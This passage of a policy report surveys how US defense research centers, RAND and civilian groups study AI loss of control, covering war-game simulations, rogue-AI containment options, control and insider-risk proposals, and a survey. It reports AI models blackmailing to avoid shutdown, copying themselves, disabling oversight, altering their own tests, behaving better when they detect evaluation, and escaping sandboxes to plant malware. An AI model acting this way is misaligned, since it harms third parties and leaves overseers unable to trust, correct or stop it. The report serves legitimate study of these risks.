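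Simulations with several turns can show how a crisis develops over time, which a single judgment can't. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for nations in a conflict, choosing from a fixed catalogue of actions each turn. The conflicts were set in three regions of the world. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The average score for the simulated harm to noncombatants that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

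These models are now old, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The gap between Llama and Gemini is probably the more lasting finding, because it suggests that a military's choice of model affects how much risk it takes on. The rise over time is harder to interpret, because human commanders may also accept more harm as a war gets worse.

Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. According to Chupilkin, models in simulations from 2024 escalated crises, differed from one another and responded inconsistently. Hou and Lax report in their literature review, *Large Language Models and Defense Strategy*, that models may default to aggressive or biased answers when a situation is ambiguous.

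These results may not predict what would happen in a real headquarters, where a model would usually advise officers who could question or ignore it, and where the military might have adapted it for the job. A simulation also gives a model no reason to respond as if the deaths were real. Drinkall accepts much of this criticism and doesn't claim to predict how adapted military systems would behave. Chupilkin also warns that low scores in a stylized exercise don't show that a model is safe for military use.

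The objection is a good reason not to treat these numbers as forecasts, but it is less reassuring about the risk because it assumes officers will catch bad advice, which the Patriot operator and the people who followed the robot failed to do. The military is also moving toward the uses that the simulations imitate. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft for Thunderforge, a system of AI agents that, under human oversight, drafts plans and wargames courses of action for the commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

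A more informative experiment would give a model's advice to some human staffs but not others, then compare the orders the two groups issue. IDA may be well placed to run it, since its list of AI services includes using frontier AI in wargames. It is unclear whether the models in those games play commanders, advise human players or just help write the scenarios.

### Runaway AI in CNA's reports

CNA has discussed the possibility of AI escaping human control more openly than the other three centers, mostly to discount it. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018) compared common fears about military AI with the technology and with how forces operate. Its first heading was "AI will destroy the world". Lewis replied that such fears depend on general AI, while every existing system was narrow and did one job. Google's Go-playing program, for example, would have to start learning again if the board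 size changed. He considered general AI a distant goal "if it is achievable at all".

Lewis wanted attention to go to the risks that could hurt people soon. He recalled a BP chief executive who made safety his priority and required lids on coffee cups, three years before the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Lewis saw the debate over runaway AI as a similar distraction. But if general AI arrives early, focusing on familiar hazards such as civilian casualties and friendly fire would be the distraction.

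His Navy report the next year opened with a chapter called "Avoiding SKYNET", after the computer network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Lewis wrote that the Pentagon couldn't build such a system even if it wanted to. In a footnote he added that the risks of general AI shouldn't be downplayed but needed a separate discussion. Other CNA staff also distinguished narrow AI from general AI. Stumborg and Hughes (2019) attached definitions of both to their comments on a federal plan for AI standards.

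This position was reasonable in 2018, but some AI systems no longer fit Lewis's division between narrow and general AI. The Claude agent that attacked a real software project in the UK test was more general than a Go program but fell short of Skynet. CNAS (2026) expects militaries to adopt AI agents for tasks from logistics to offensive cyber operations over the next few years, and warns that general-purpose models can fail in new ways and deceive their users.

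The 2023 nuclear report uses "alignment" to mean choosing a task that suits the tool. McDonnell and colleagues add in a footnote that matching tasks to tools may become less of a problem if researchers succeed in building more flexible AI. Researchers who worry about misalignment use the term differently, and for them the problem becomes serious as AI becomes more general.

The CNA study closest to that researcher's concerns is the oldest. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, surveyed the state of AI and robotics, looked for gaps in what the Pentagon understood, and recommended ten further lines of study. He argued that AI is "fundamentally unpredictable", and that people would become less able to predict and control autonomous systems as the systems became more complex. He also saw a tradeoff in recent breakthroughs between high performance and understanding how the machine achieved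 it.

Ilachinski's example was the 2016 match in which a Go program made a move so strange that the champion Lee Sedol left the room for 15 minutes. He didn't expect operators to suddenly lose control of existing drones. He thought the military would know it had entered a new age when a weapon first astonished its own operator in the same way. He pointed out that Directive 3000.09 required testers to analyze emergent behavior, but existing test methods couldn't do this. A system that keeps learning, he added, would need retesting throughout its life. He also proposed simulations to study how groups of autonomous machines behave together.

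This analysis explains how people could lose the ability to predict a machine even without an enemy or a broken part. Losing that ability is a large part of losing control of the machine. The analysis does not cover a machine that pursues a goal its operators never intended or works to avoid correction.

Lewis's separate discussion of general AI may have taken place at CNA since then, but there is no public sign of it so far. One web search for CNA work from 2025 and 2026 on agents and language models returned no CNA page. A single search is not enough to draw a conclusion about CNA, especially since it gives much of its advice in person.

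### Where escalation and loss of control part

Of the concepts defense analysts already use, escalation is the closest to loss of control. Both lead to a result that nobody chose, sometimes even when every machine works as designed. Both become more likely when machines act faster than people can follow. A headquarters staff that passively loses control of its targeting tool may also start a war if the tool is wrong about a nuclear-armed rival.

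Unintended escalation differs from loss of control in that people can still stop the machine. After the Navy boat fires on the frigate, the admiral can switch the boat off, but he can't stop the frigate from responding or persuade Beijing that the shot was a software error. In a loss of control, people can't stop the machine itself, and it can be dangerous even without a rival state.

The two problems also need different remedies. Hotlines, agreed rules for drones and slower decisions can prevent a war that neither side wants, but they would do nothing about an agent that hides its activity from its operators. Tests for that kind of behavior wouldn't have settled the argument over the underwater drone. Both problems arise when a weapon fails to obey an order to break off during a crisis. CNA's reports cover the crisis thoroughly but treat the weapon's failure to obey mostly as a malfunction.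 RAND has gone further and asked how general AI could itself make relations between states less stable.

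## How RAND treats loss of control

RAND is the best comparison for the four centers because it also runs three defense FFRDCs under the same acquisition rules. The Arroyo Center works for the Army, Project AIR FORCE for the Air Force, and the National Defense Research Institute for the Office of the Secretary, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy and the Marine Corps. RAND's fourth FFRDC, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, works for the Department of Homeland Security. All four RAND centers produce only studies and analysis, so they are more like CNA and IDA's main center than like Lincoln Laboratory or the SEI.

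RAND also has a Global and Emerging Risks division, which studies threats to civilization and global security and accepts money from philanthropists. According to RAND, the division houses the Center on AI, Security, and Technology and the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence). RAND doesn't list the division among its FFRDCs, so a report from it on loss of control isn't evidence that a defense FFRDC has studied the subject.

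### Five problems for national security

In March 2025 Jim Mitre, who heads Global and Emerging Risks, testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. His statement, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on a paper that he and Joel Predd had published in February. Mitre called the timing of AGI uncertain but its arrival plausible enough to plan for, and he described five problems it could cause:

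- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate in kind.
- Systemic shifts in power: AGI might change what wins wars, for instance by making it easier to find forces than to hide them. The countries that adopt it best would gain the most, even if others invented it.
- Dangerous weapons for nonexperts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides people through the steps of making malware or a weapon of mass destruction.
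- Artificial entities: AGI might act so autonomously that it becomes an independent actor in world affairs.
- Instability: the race to build AGI might raise tensions and lead to a war, because governments act on what they believe their rivals can do.

RAND treats loss of control as part of the problem of artificial entities. Mitre asks senators to imagine an AGI with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its developer's systems and acts across the internet. It might be misaligned and cause harm that its designers never intended. In the extreme case, its goal would give it a reason to resist being shut down.

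An AI agent could have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death. If the Army depot's purchasing agent exists to close orders, avoiding shutdown would help it do its job, because it can't close orders after someone switches it off. The agent would have few ways to avoid shutdown if it could only fill in order forms, but many more if it could write software and spread it to other computers.

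Mitre makes the argument in one paragraph of a three-page statement. The paragraph names the risk and outlines how it would arise, and its only reference is to 2023 Senate testimony by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a video about his own testimony, Mitre also listed a loss-of-control scenario among the contingencies the government should plan for.

Mitre stressed in a June 2025 talk that progress on one of the five problems could worsen another, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government worried about artificial entities might make its companies test every new model for a year before using it, but a rival that didn't wait might get the wonder weapon first. A government worried mainly about wonder weapons might hurry, which would leave less time to find misalignment and would probably alarm its rivals.

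RAND has published both sides of the debate over whether a faster race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when countries don't know how close their rivals are, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. But Kreps's argument is about miscalculation between governments, and a shorter race would not fix a misaligned system.

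In the same collection, James Fearon is skeptical about wonder weapons. He argues that AGI wouldn't let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because nobody could test such a complex attack realistically and the defender would have many ways to foil it. He worries more about small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, governments have less reason to rush and can more easily manage the conflict between speed and safety. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders who wrongly expected a disarming attack might still strike first.

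### Planning for an emergency

The July 2025 report by Somani and colleagues covers what a plan for loss of control would need. It divides the work into detection, escalation (passing a warning to people with the authority to act) and containment. RAND's summary of the 61-page report gives the findings but not the methods behind them, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge.

An AI company would be lucky to detect that one of its agents had copied itself to an outside server. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. If anyone could download and modify the model, there might be nobody monitoring it at all.

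The engineers then have to decide whom to tell. Companies' safety frameworks differ on this, and there is no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. If the engineers wait too long, containment may fail because the agent already controls substantial resources. Firewalls and malware detection would still be essential, but Somani and colleagues doubt these measures would be enough.

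Their main recommendations are as follows:

| Stage | Governments | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agree on a definition and on criteria for detection; share information, including on who has large computing resources | Develop standard benchmarks and make them more reliable |
| Escalation | Consider mandatory reporting of risks and incidents; protect whistleblowers; coordinate with other countries | Write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly |
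| Containment | Strengthen the security of AI models and the techniques behind them | Prepare rapid, flexible containment measures; build safety cases |

A safety case is the same kind of structured argument as the assurance cases that IDA's researchers recommend. The advice on reporting and rehearsals is useful even to a government that doubts AGI will ever exist, because less capable agents can also escape human control. The advice on containment is vaguer, because it describes good measures as "rapid and flexible" without identifying any.

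In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) examined how officials might respond if detection failed. Starting in spring 2025, they ran the same two-hour crisis exercise four times, with different players each time. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government doesn't know who launched it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide, and have begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

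Before the players knew who was responsible, their preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. If it was China, they would have treated the attack as an act of war and tried to preempt further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could do both. Mistaking a rogue AI for China could therefore lead to an unintended war with the country whose help was most needed. The CNA reports on escalation don't cover this link between loss of control and war.

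The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They doubted the government could shut down selected machines on short notice. They wanted a way to analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and many noted that the people able to do this mostly work for private companies. Once they knew an AI was responsible, they wanted to understand its motives and how to communicate with it.

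These results show what informed people would ask for in such a crisis, but they can't show how likely the crisis is. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had a single official. Smith and colleagues wrote a scenario in which the agents had spread around the world before anyone identified them. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, but that conclusion followed largely from how the scenario was written.

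In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that governments similarly relied on whatever information the AI developer chose to share, and they suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more. The Pentagon, as a large customer, could presumably do the same.

### If a rogue AI has already spread

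In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a worst case in which an AI is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He considers only measures that the United States might take alone, quickly and with global effect, and finds serious problems with all three that he examines.

One option Vermeer examines for stopping an AI that has escaped human control is to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. He considers the effect on computers highly uncertain, partly because ordinary buildings provide shielding. The pulses could cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

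Another option is to shut down the internet. A complete shutdown is probably not feasible because the internet's networks are redundant and widely distributed, and a partial one would disrupt essential services. A capable AI might also find ways to communicate without the systems that make the internet convenient for people. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and responders would then have to remove it without using the internet.

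Vermeer thinks specialized AI tools might work better, though they are still speculative. They would find and remove the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. They would have an advantage because their operators could give them whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its resources. But these tools might lose if they were strictly limited, and giving them enough independence to win could cause a second loss of control.

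Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, so his paper doesn't show that a rogue AI would be unstoppable. A less advanced system, or one that people caught early, might be much easier to stop.

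### RAND's skepticism about extinction

Vermeer, who has also worked on rogue AI, and two RAND colleagues published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. They found that AI could conceivably cause human extinction but that this would be extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Nuclear war and climate change seemed unlikely to kill everyone even with an AI's help, but pandemics were a bigger threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer wrote that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns for him than "AI doom".

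The difficulty comes from how much the AI would need. Drawing on the extinction study, Vermeer writes that it would need goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale, deep integration with systems that affect the physical world, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Data centers need electricity and spare parts, and today people supply both.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* disputes this conclusion. The organization argues that an AI that had already taken control of society could get some people to kill others, as human rulers have done in past genocides. The AI would also have no deadline, since people who had lost control would probably never regain it.

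The reply is strong on what might follow a permanent takeover, but it assumes the takeover happens, which may be the hardest step. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how easily an AI could gain lasting control, and the RAND finding doesn't settle that. The finding is also a poor reason to ignore lesser disasters, because an AI could kill thousands of people and evade shutdown for months without coming close to causing human extinction. Vermeer himself wants stronger safety measures and risk planning, but doesn't think AI research should stop.

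RAND had already examined AI as a possible cause of catastrophe in a report that also covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the report.

### Gradual loss of control and other work from 2026

People might also lose control without any attack, by gradually handing over their power to decide. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model mathematically how this could happen in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agency as "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value".

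Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments and organizations track how many humans belong to "decisive coalitions". In voting theory, a decisive coalition is a group that can settle an outcome whatever everyone else wants. Suppose a five-member board approves military targets by majority vote, and AI systems replace its members one at a time. With two AI members, the three humans can still decide any case if they agree. After one more replacement, the two remaining humans can't carry a vote without support from an AI member.

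They also want organizations to check whether they could return decisions to people. For the targeting board, that would mean keeping enough trained officers to fill the seats again. This is the most direct treatment of passive loss of control in RAND's work, and a military headquarters could follow the advice fairly easily. However, a board of five humans who approve whatever their software recommends would pass a check that only counts filled seats.

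Other RAND researchers focus on resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, writes that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as agents spread, so countries will need to manage them to keep the benefits of AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to winning the race or slowing it. Their proposals include making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, which would more obviously help against a hostile country than against a misaligned AI.

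In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US experts which laws and policies would do most to prevent catastrophes, including loss of human control. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The method is useful when data is scarce, but agreement among 24 experts doesn't guarantee that they are right.

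RAND has analyzed loss of control and proposed responses in much more depth than the four centers have in public. It has done less to measure the risk. We found no RAND experiment on how often AI models resist or evade control, and crisis games and expert surveys can't measure this.

### Which divisions did the work, and who paid

Three of the publications have funding statements that identify both their origin and their funding:

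| Publication | Part of RAND | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps and colleagues, essays on the AGI race | Global and Emerging Risks, Technology and Security Policy Center | RAND's income from operations and philanthropic gifts |
| Smith and colleagues, crisis exercises | Global and Emerging Risks, Center for the Geopolitics of AGI | RAND's income from operations and gifts, including philanthropic ones |
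| Vermeer, options against a rogue AI | Global and Emerging Risks, Center for the Geopolitics of AGI | RAND's income from operations and gifts, including philanthropic ones |

RAND started all three projects itself. The donors named in all three statements include Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and Longview, and RAND says donors have no influence over findings. The Pentagon may have contributed indirectly, because RAND's income from operations could include money from government contracts, but nothing in the statements suggests that a Pentagon office commissioned the work.

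Mitre's testimony has no funding statement, and he gave it as his own opinion. Searches did not show which RAND division produced the 2024 report on catastrophic risks, the July 2025 emergency study, the extinction study or the 2026 publications, or who paid for them. RAND's homeland security center is a plausible source for the 2024 report, since it studies threats and national preparedness. If it did produce the report, an FFRDC has named AI as a potential catastrophe, but in work for a civilian department.

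No RAND report on loss of control is known to have come from a defense FFRDC. RAND's National Security Research Division operates the National Defense Research Institute, and the division's research agenda includes the security implications of emerging technologies. Of 100 titles listed for the division in RAND's *All Publications*, ten mention AI or language models, and none mentions loss of control or AGI. The ten include a guide to AI security, a study of how well language models understand technical policy reports, and a research agenda on AI and defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

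Titles are weak evidence, because a study of AI in defense could discuss loss of control in a chapter. The list also leaves out the Arroyo Center and Project AIR FORCE.

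## How civilian safety organizations present the risk to the military

Several civilian organizations have tried to explain misalignment to the Pentagon in terms it already uses. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) presents it as a problem for testing and procurement. Apollo Research compares AI models to employees with security clearances and wants to add misalignment to the Pentagon's existing AI standards. IST has asked national security professionals how likely they think loss of control is. These organizations aren't FFRDCs, so they can choose their own subjects but lack special access to government data.

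### The argument of *Off Target*

*Off Target* is a working paper for national security officials. Its funder is Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organization formerly called Open Philanthropy. The paper starts with failures that defense testers know well, including the Patriot battery that missed the Scud at Dhahran and the two allied aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003. CNAS treats these as failures of reliability and argues that misalignment is a separate problem. The argument rests on three premises:

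- Misalignment can arise in training, without any adversary.
- It may get worse as systems become more capable.
- Existing defense testing doesn't look for it.

There is strong evidence that models can become misaligned without an adversary. Besides the experiment with the coin, CNAS describes a robotic arm that was trained to grasp objects using ratings from people who watched it through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly trained frontier models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and similar shortcuts have appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for its own code so that it seemed to have succeeded, even when instructed not to.

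The premise about capability is only partly convincing. A misaligned system will probably do more damage as it gets better at its job. For example, a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets would find more of them. It is much less clear that more capable systems are misaligned more often. CNAS reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were big improvements on earlier models and cheated unusually often, but that both companies' later models were more capable and misbehaved less.

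CNAS argues that defense testers' methods suit conventional software, which engineers can check by tracing its rules, though it never states outright that the testers ignore misalignment. A neural network has up to trillions of learned numbers and no readable rules, and a model with the wrong goal may still behave correctly in every test. Models may also detect that they are being tested. On some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more, which is direct evidence that recognizing a test can make a model look safer than it is.

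The public record only partly supports this premise. IDA made much the same argument about black boxes in a 2020 briefing to the Air Force, and Directive 3000.09 requires testers to analyze unanticipated emergent behavior. The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. But no public experiment found so far from the four centers checks whether a model behaves differently when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

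CNAS also suspects that misalignment is more likely in military use than elsewhere. War produces situations that training didn't cover, and enemies deliberately create more. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while a military model might have to keep secrets, deceive an enemy or support the use of force. It would have to do these things when authorized without learning to deceive its own side. The argument is plausible, but CNAS acknowledges that little research has examined whether military settings affect misalignment. A defense research center with access to real military systems could do that research more easily than a think tank.

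The paper recommends that the government treat alignment as separate from reliability when it buys, tests and deploys AI. Its more specific proposals include:

- building test environments that closely imitate national security systems, as cyber ranges do for computer networks;
- running red-team exercises that assume the model is working against its operators, in which people with the model's access try to cause harm without getting caught;
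- buying from at least two independent developers, so that one flaw doesn't affect every system and one model can check another;
- using cryptography to verify how a developer trained a model without exposing trade secrets;
- paying for alignment research that companies are likely to neglect, through agencies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

It also warns that a procurement office could easily make the mistake of rejecting every model whose written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can sometimes catch such a plan there. If the government rejected all of these models, developers might train their models to stop writing the plans down, so the models would look better but be harder to monitor.

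### Models as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, suggest that the government already has most of a solution in its programs against spies, leakers and careless employees. They reduce the usual definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorized access to information, networks, people or other important resources, and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. They cite several sources for counting unintentional damage, including the CERT Insider Threat Center, which is part of the SEI.

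AI models increasingly have access to sensitive military systems and data. They now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, whose agents may work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. In experiments, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and tried to disable their oversight. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such experiments don't necessarily predict how models will behave in use.

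Most existing rules define an insider as a person or as "personnel", so the programs built on them may not cover an AI model. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its insider threat guide for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new guide covers people who use AI to deceive employees, but it still does not cover AI systems that are themselves insiders.

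The government checks people against common guidelines before it clears them, keeps vetting them afterward, and monitors what they do on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues want to adapt each of these measures for AI models. Testers would try to provoke a model into misusing its access in the setting where it will work. Monitors would then watch the model while it is in use, and report and block any attempted misuse. Further controls would limit the harm if both testing and monitoring failed. A formal program would also list the behaviors that disqualify a model and set out how to contain it, revoke its permissions and review the case.

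The Army depot could apply this to its purchasing agent fairly easily. It would test the agent on realistic orders before giving it a budget, log every purchase, and suspend the agent's account if it bought parts nobody had requested. It would also repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model, much as the government periodically reinvestigates people with clearances.

The analogy between an AI agent and a human insider holds best for access. Depot managers have to decide how much to trust a clerk or an AI agent with passwords, and the depot's outer defenses won't help if that trust is misplaced. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from a British defense think tank, notes that the usual definition of an insider still works if "entity" replaces "person". Screening before access, monitoring afterward and good governance throughout also apply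 to AI agents.

Graves (2026) adds in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that an agency would have to assess the damage afterward. If a model had distorted intelligence reports for six months, patching it would not correct the decisions officials had based on those reports. The agency would need records of which reports the model had shaped.

In other respects a model is unlike a human insider:

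- Motive: people betray their employers for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion. A model has no debts for an investigator to find.
- Warning signs: RUSI points out that security staff struggle to identify valid signs of trouble in people, and know even less about what to look for in AI.
- Physical reach: most AI systems can damage physical objects only through other equipment, though robots are narrowing this difference.
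- Inspection: as Graves observes, an agency can pause a model, copy it, test it at scale and partly read its internal activity. It can't do this to an employee.
- Numbers: a clearance covers one person, but thousands of copies of a model may share a flaw.

Pistillo and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the two kinds of insider risk "functionally indistinguishable". They also count a model's unintentional errors as insider risk, because human insiders can do harm by accident. Graves defines insider risk more narrowly and treats a made-up answer as an accuracy problem. Her definition is more useful here, because the broader one would count almost every malfunction on a classified network as an insider case.

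It is also unclear how well the human programs work. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades, and investigators identified him with evidence from a Russian source rather than through routine monitoring. RUSI says many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them. Being able to run thousands of controlled tests on a model may be more useful than anything its operators can borrow from vetting people.

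### Adding misalignment to existing tests

Apollo Research's earlier proposal, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), starts from two principles already in government AI standards, reliability and governability, rather than from the analogy. Scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, would violate both, so the Pentagon could test for it without adopting a new principle.

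To test reliability, evaluators would check whether a model tries to disable its oversight, copy itself elsewhere, underperform on purpose, sabotage a task, leak information, cheat on a measure of success, secretly use a restricted tool, or lie about what it has done. Governability needs a different kind of test, because a model that passes these checks could still be scheming. Control evaluations assume that the scheming went unnoticed and check whether the safeguards would still contain the harm and let people switch the model off.

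Apollo Research assigns these tests to the Pentagon's existing testing stages. Developmental testing, in controlled conditions, would come first. Operational testing would then repeat the evaluations in realistic settings, starting with low stakes, few permissions and unclassified information. A model that showed worrying behavior would return to developmental testing. Agencies would write down the results they expect before testing begins, so that nobody could lower the standard afterward. Until new guidance exists, the Pentagon could put acceptable failure rates into its contracts for prototypes.

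This is the easiest of the civilian proposals for a defense center to adopt, because IDA's assurance cases could include such results without any change in method. Its main weakness is that testers can't verify whether a model meets the acceptable failure rate if the model recognizes most of its tests. Apollo develops evaluations of this kind, so it would benefit if the Pentagon required them.

### What national security professionals expect

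Many of the officials these papers address may already be worried. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people with experience in fields such as defense, intelligence, diplomacy and cybersecurity. IST invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government, and nearly half of that group had served in the Pentagon.

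| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three threats from AI to US national security | Adversarial misuse 72%; disinformation 51%; security flaws in AI systems 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents chose 10% or more |
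| Could operators restore safe behavior if an agent exceeded its limits? | "Depends entirely on implementation" 48%; difficult or impossible 26% |
| Must humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons? | Yes 96% |

The median estimate of the probability of loss of control was 33 percent, but a quarter of respondents put it at 15 percent or less and another quarter at 75 percent or more, so there was no consensus. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, wrongly states that 33 percent of respondents expect loss of control. It also describes the scenario as having no way to regain control, which is close to the International AI Safety Report's strict definition.

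IST's headline finding, that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable, is weaker than it sounds. It represents about 34 people, because only 56 gave concrete answers about both the risk and the acceptable level. It also includes the 16 percent of those 56 whose two answers fell in the same range, and whose estimates might have been slightly below their limits. Only 45 percent of the 56, or about 25 people, clearly thought the risk too high.

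The sample is a bigger problem because IST recruited people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. A larger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias, although the survey's foreword presents the number of respondents as a protection against bias. All the respondents were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST states that its supporters don't determine its conclusions.

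The survey is still good evidence that many experienced officials take loss of control seriously, but it can't show what share of the Pentagon agrees with them. It closed just before the main incidents of summer 2026 became public, so the answers weren't a reaction to those incidents.

### Contrived tests and real incidents

Skeptics object that much of the evidence for misalignment comes from artificial experiments. In the best-known one, Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut Claude down that afternoon and was having an affair, and Claude threatened to expose the affair. Most of the 16 models Anthropic tested in similar setups showed some tendency to blackmail. CNAS concedes that real use would rarely combine so many cues to misbehave, and Graves notes that Anthropic has since reported a blackmail rate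 near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers with a stake in the answer relied too much on anecdotes. The paper doesn't deny that future models may scheme, and it says some of the research follows good practice. The comparison is a fair reason to ask for more controlled experiments.

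A related objection is that ordinary failures do more harm, which has been true so far. *Off Target* describes Patriot failures that killed 31 people. The damage disclosed from the AI incidents of 2026 consists mainly of stolen credentials, copied data and deleted records.

They also dispute what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws and had loosened their safeguards for the test. An agent found a way onto the internet and stole the test answers. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and that the agent had followed its instructions. Newport argues that such systems are built to get around restrictions and break into servers, and he blames the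 incident on OpenAI's sloppiness.

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, answered this view in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He agreed that the agent had no malicious goals of its own, but said that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. That is enough to count as misalignment, even if OpenAI was also careless.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to explain as carelessness alone. In four cases between January and July 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

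In July, Anthropic called such cases closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a September assessment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. If Claude had simply been mistaken, the clearer evidence should have made more difference. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

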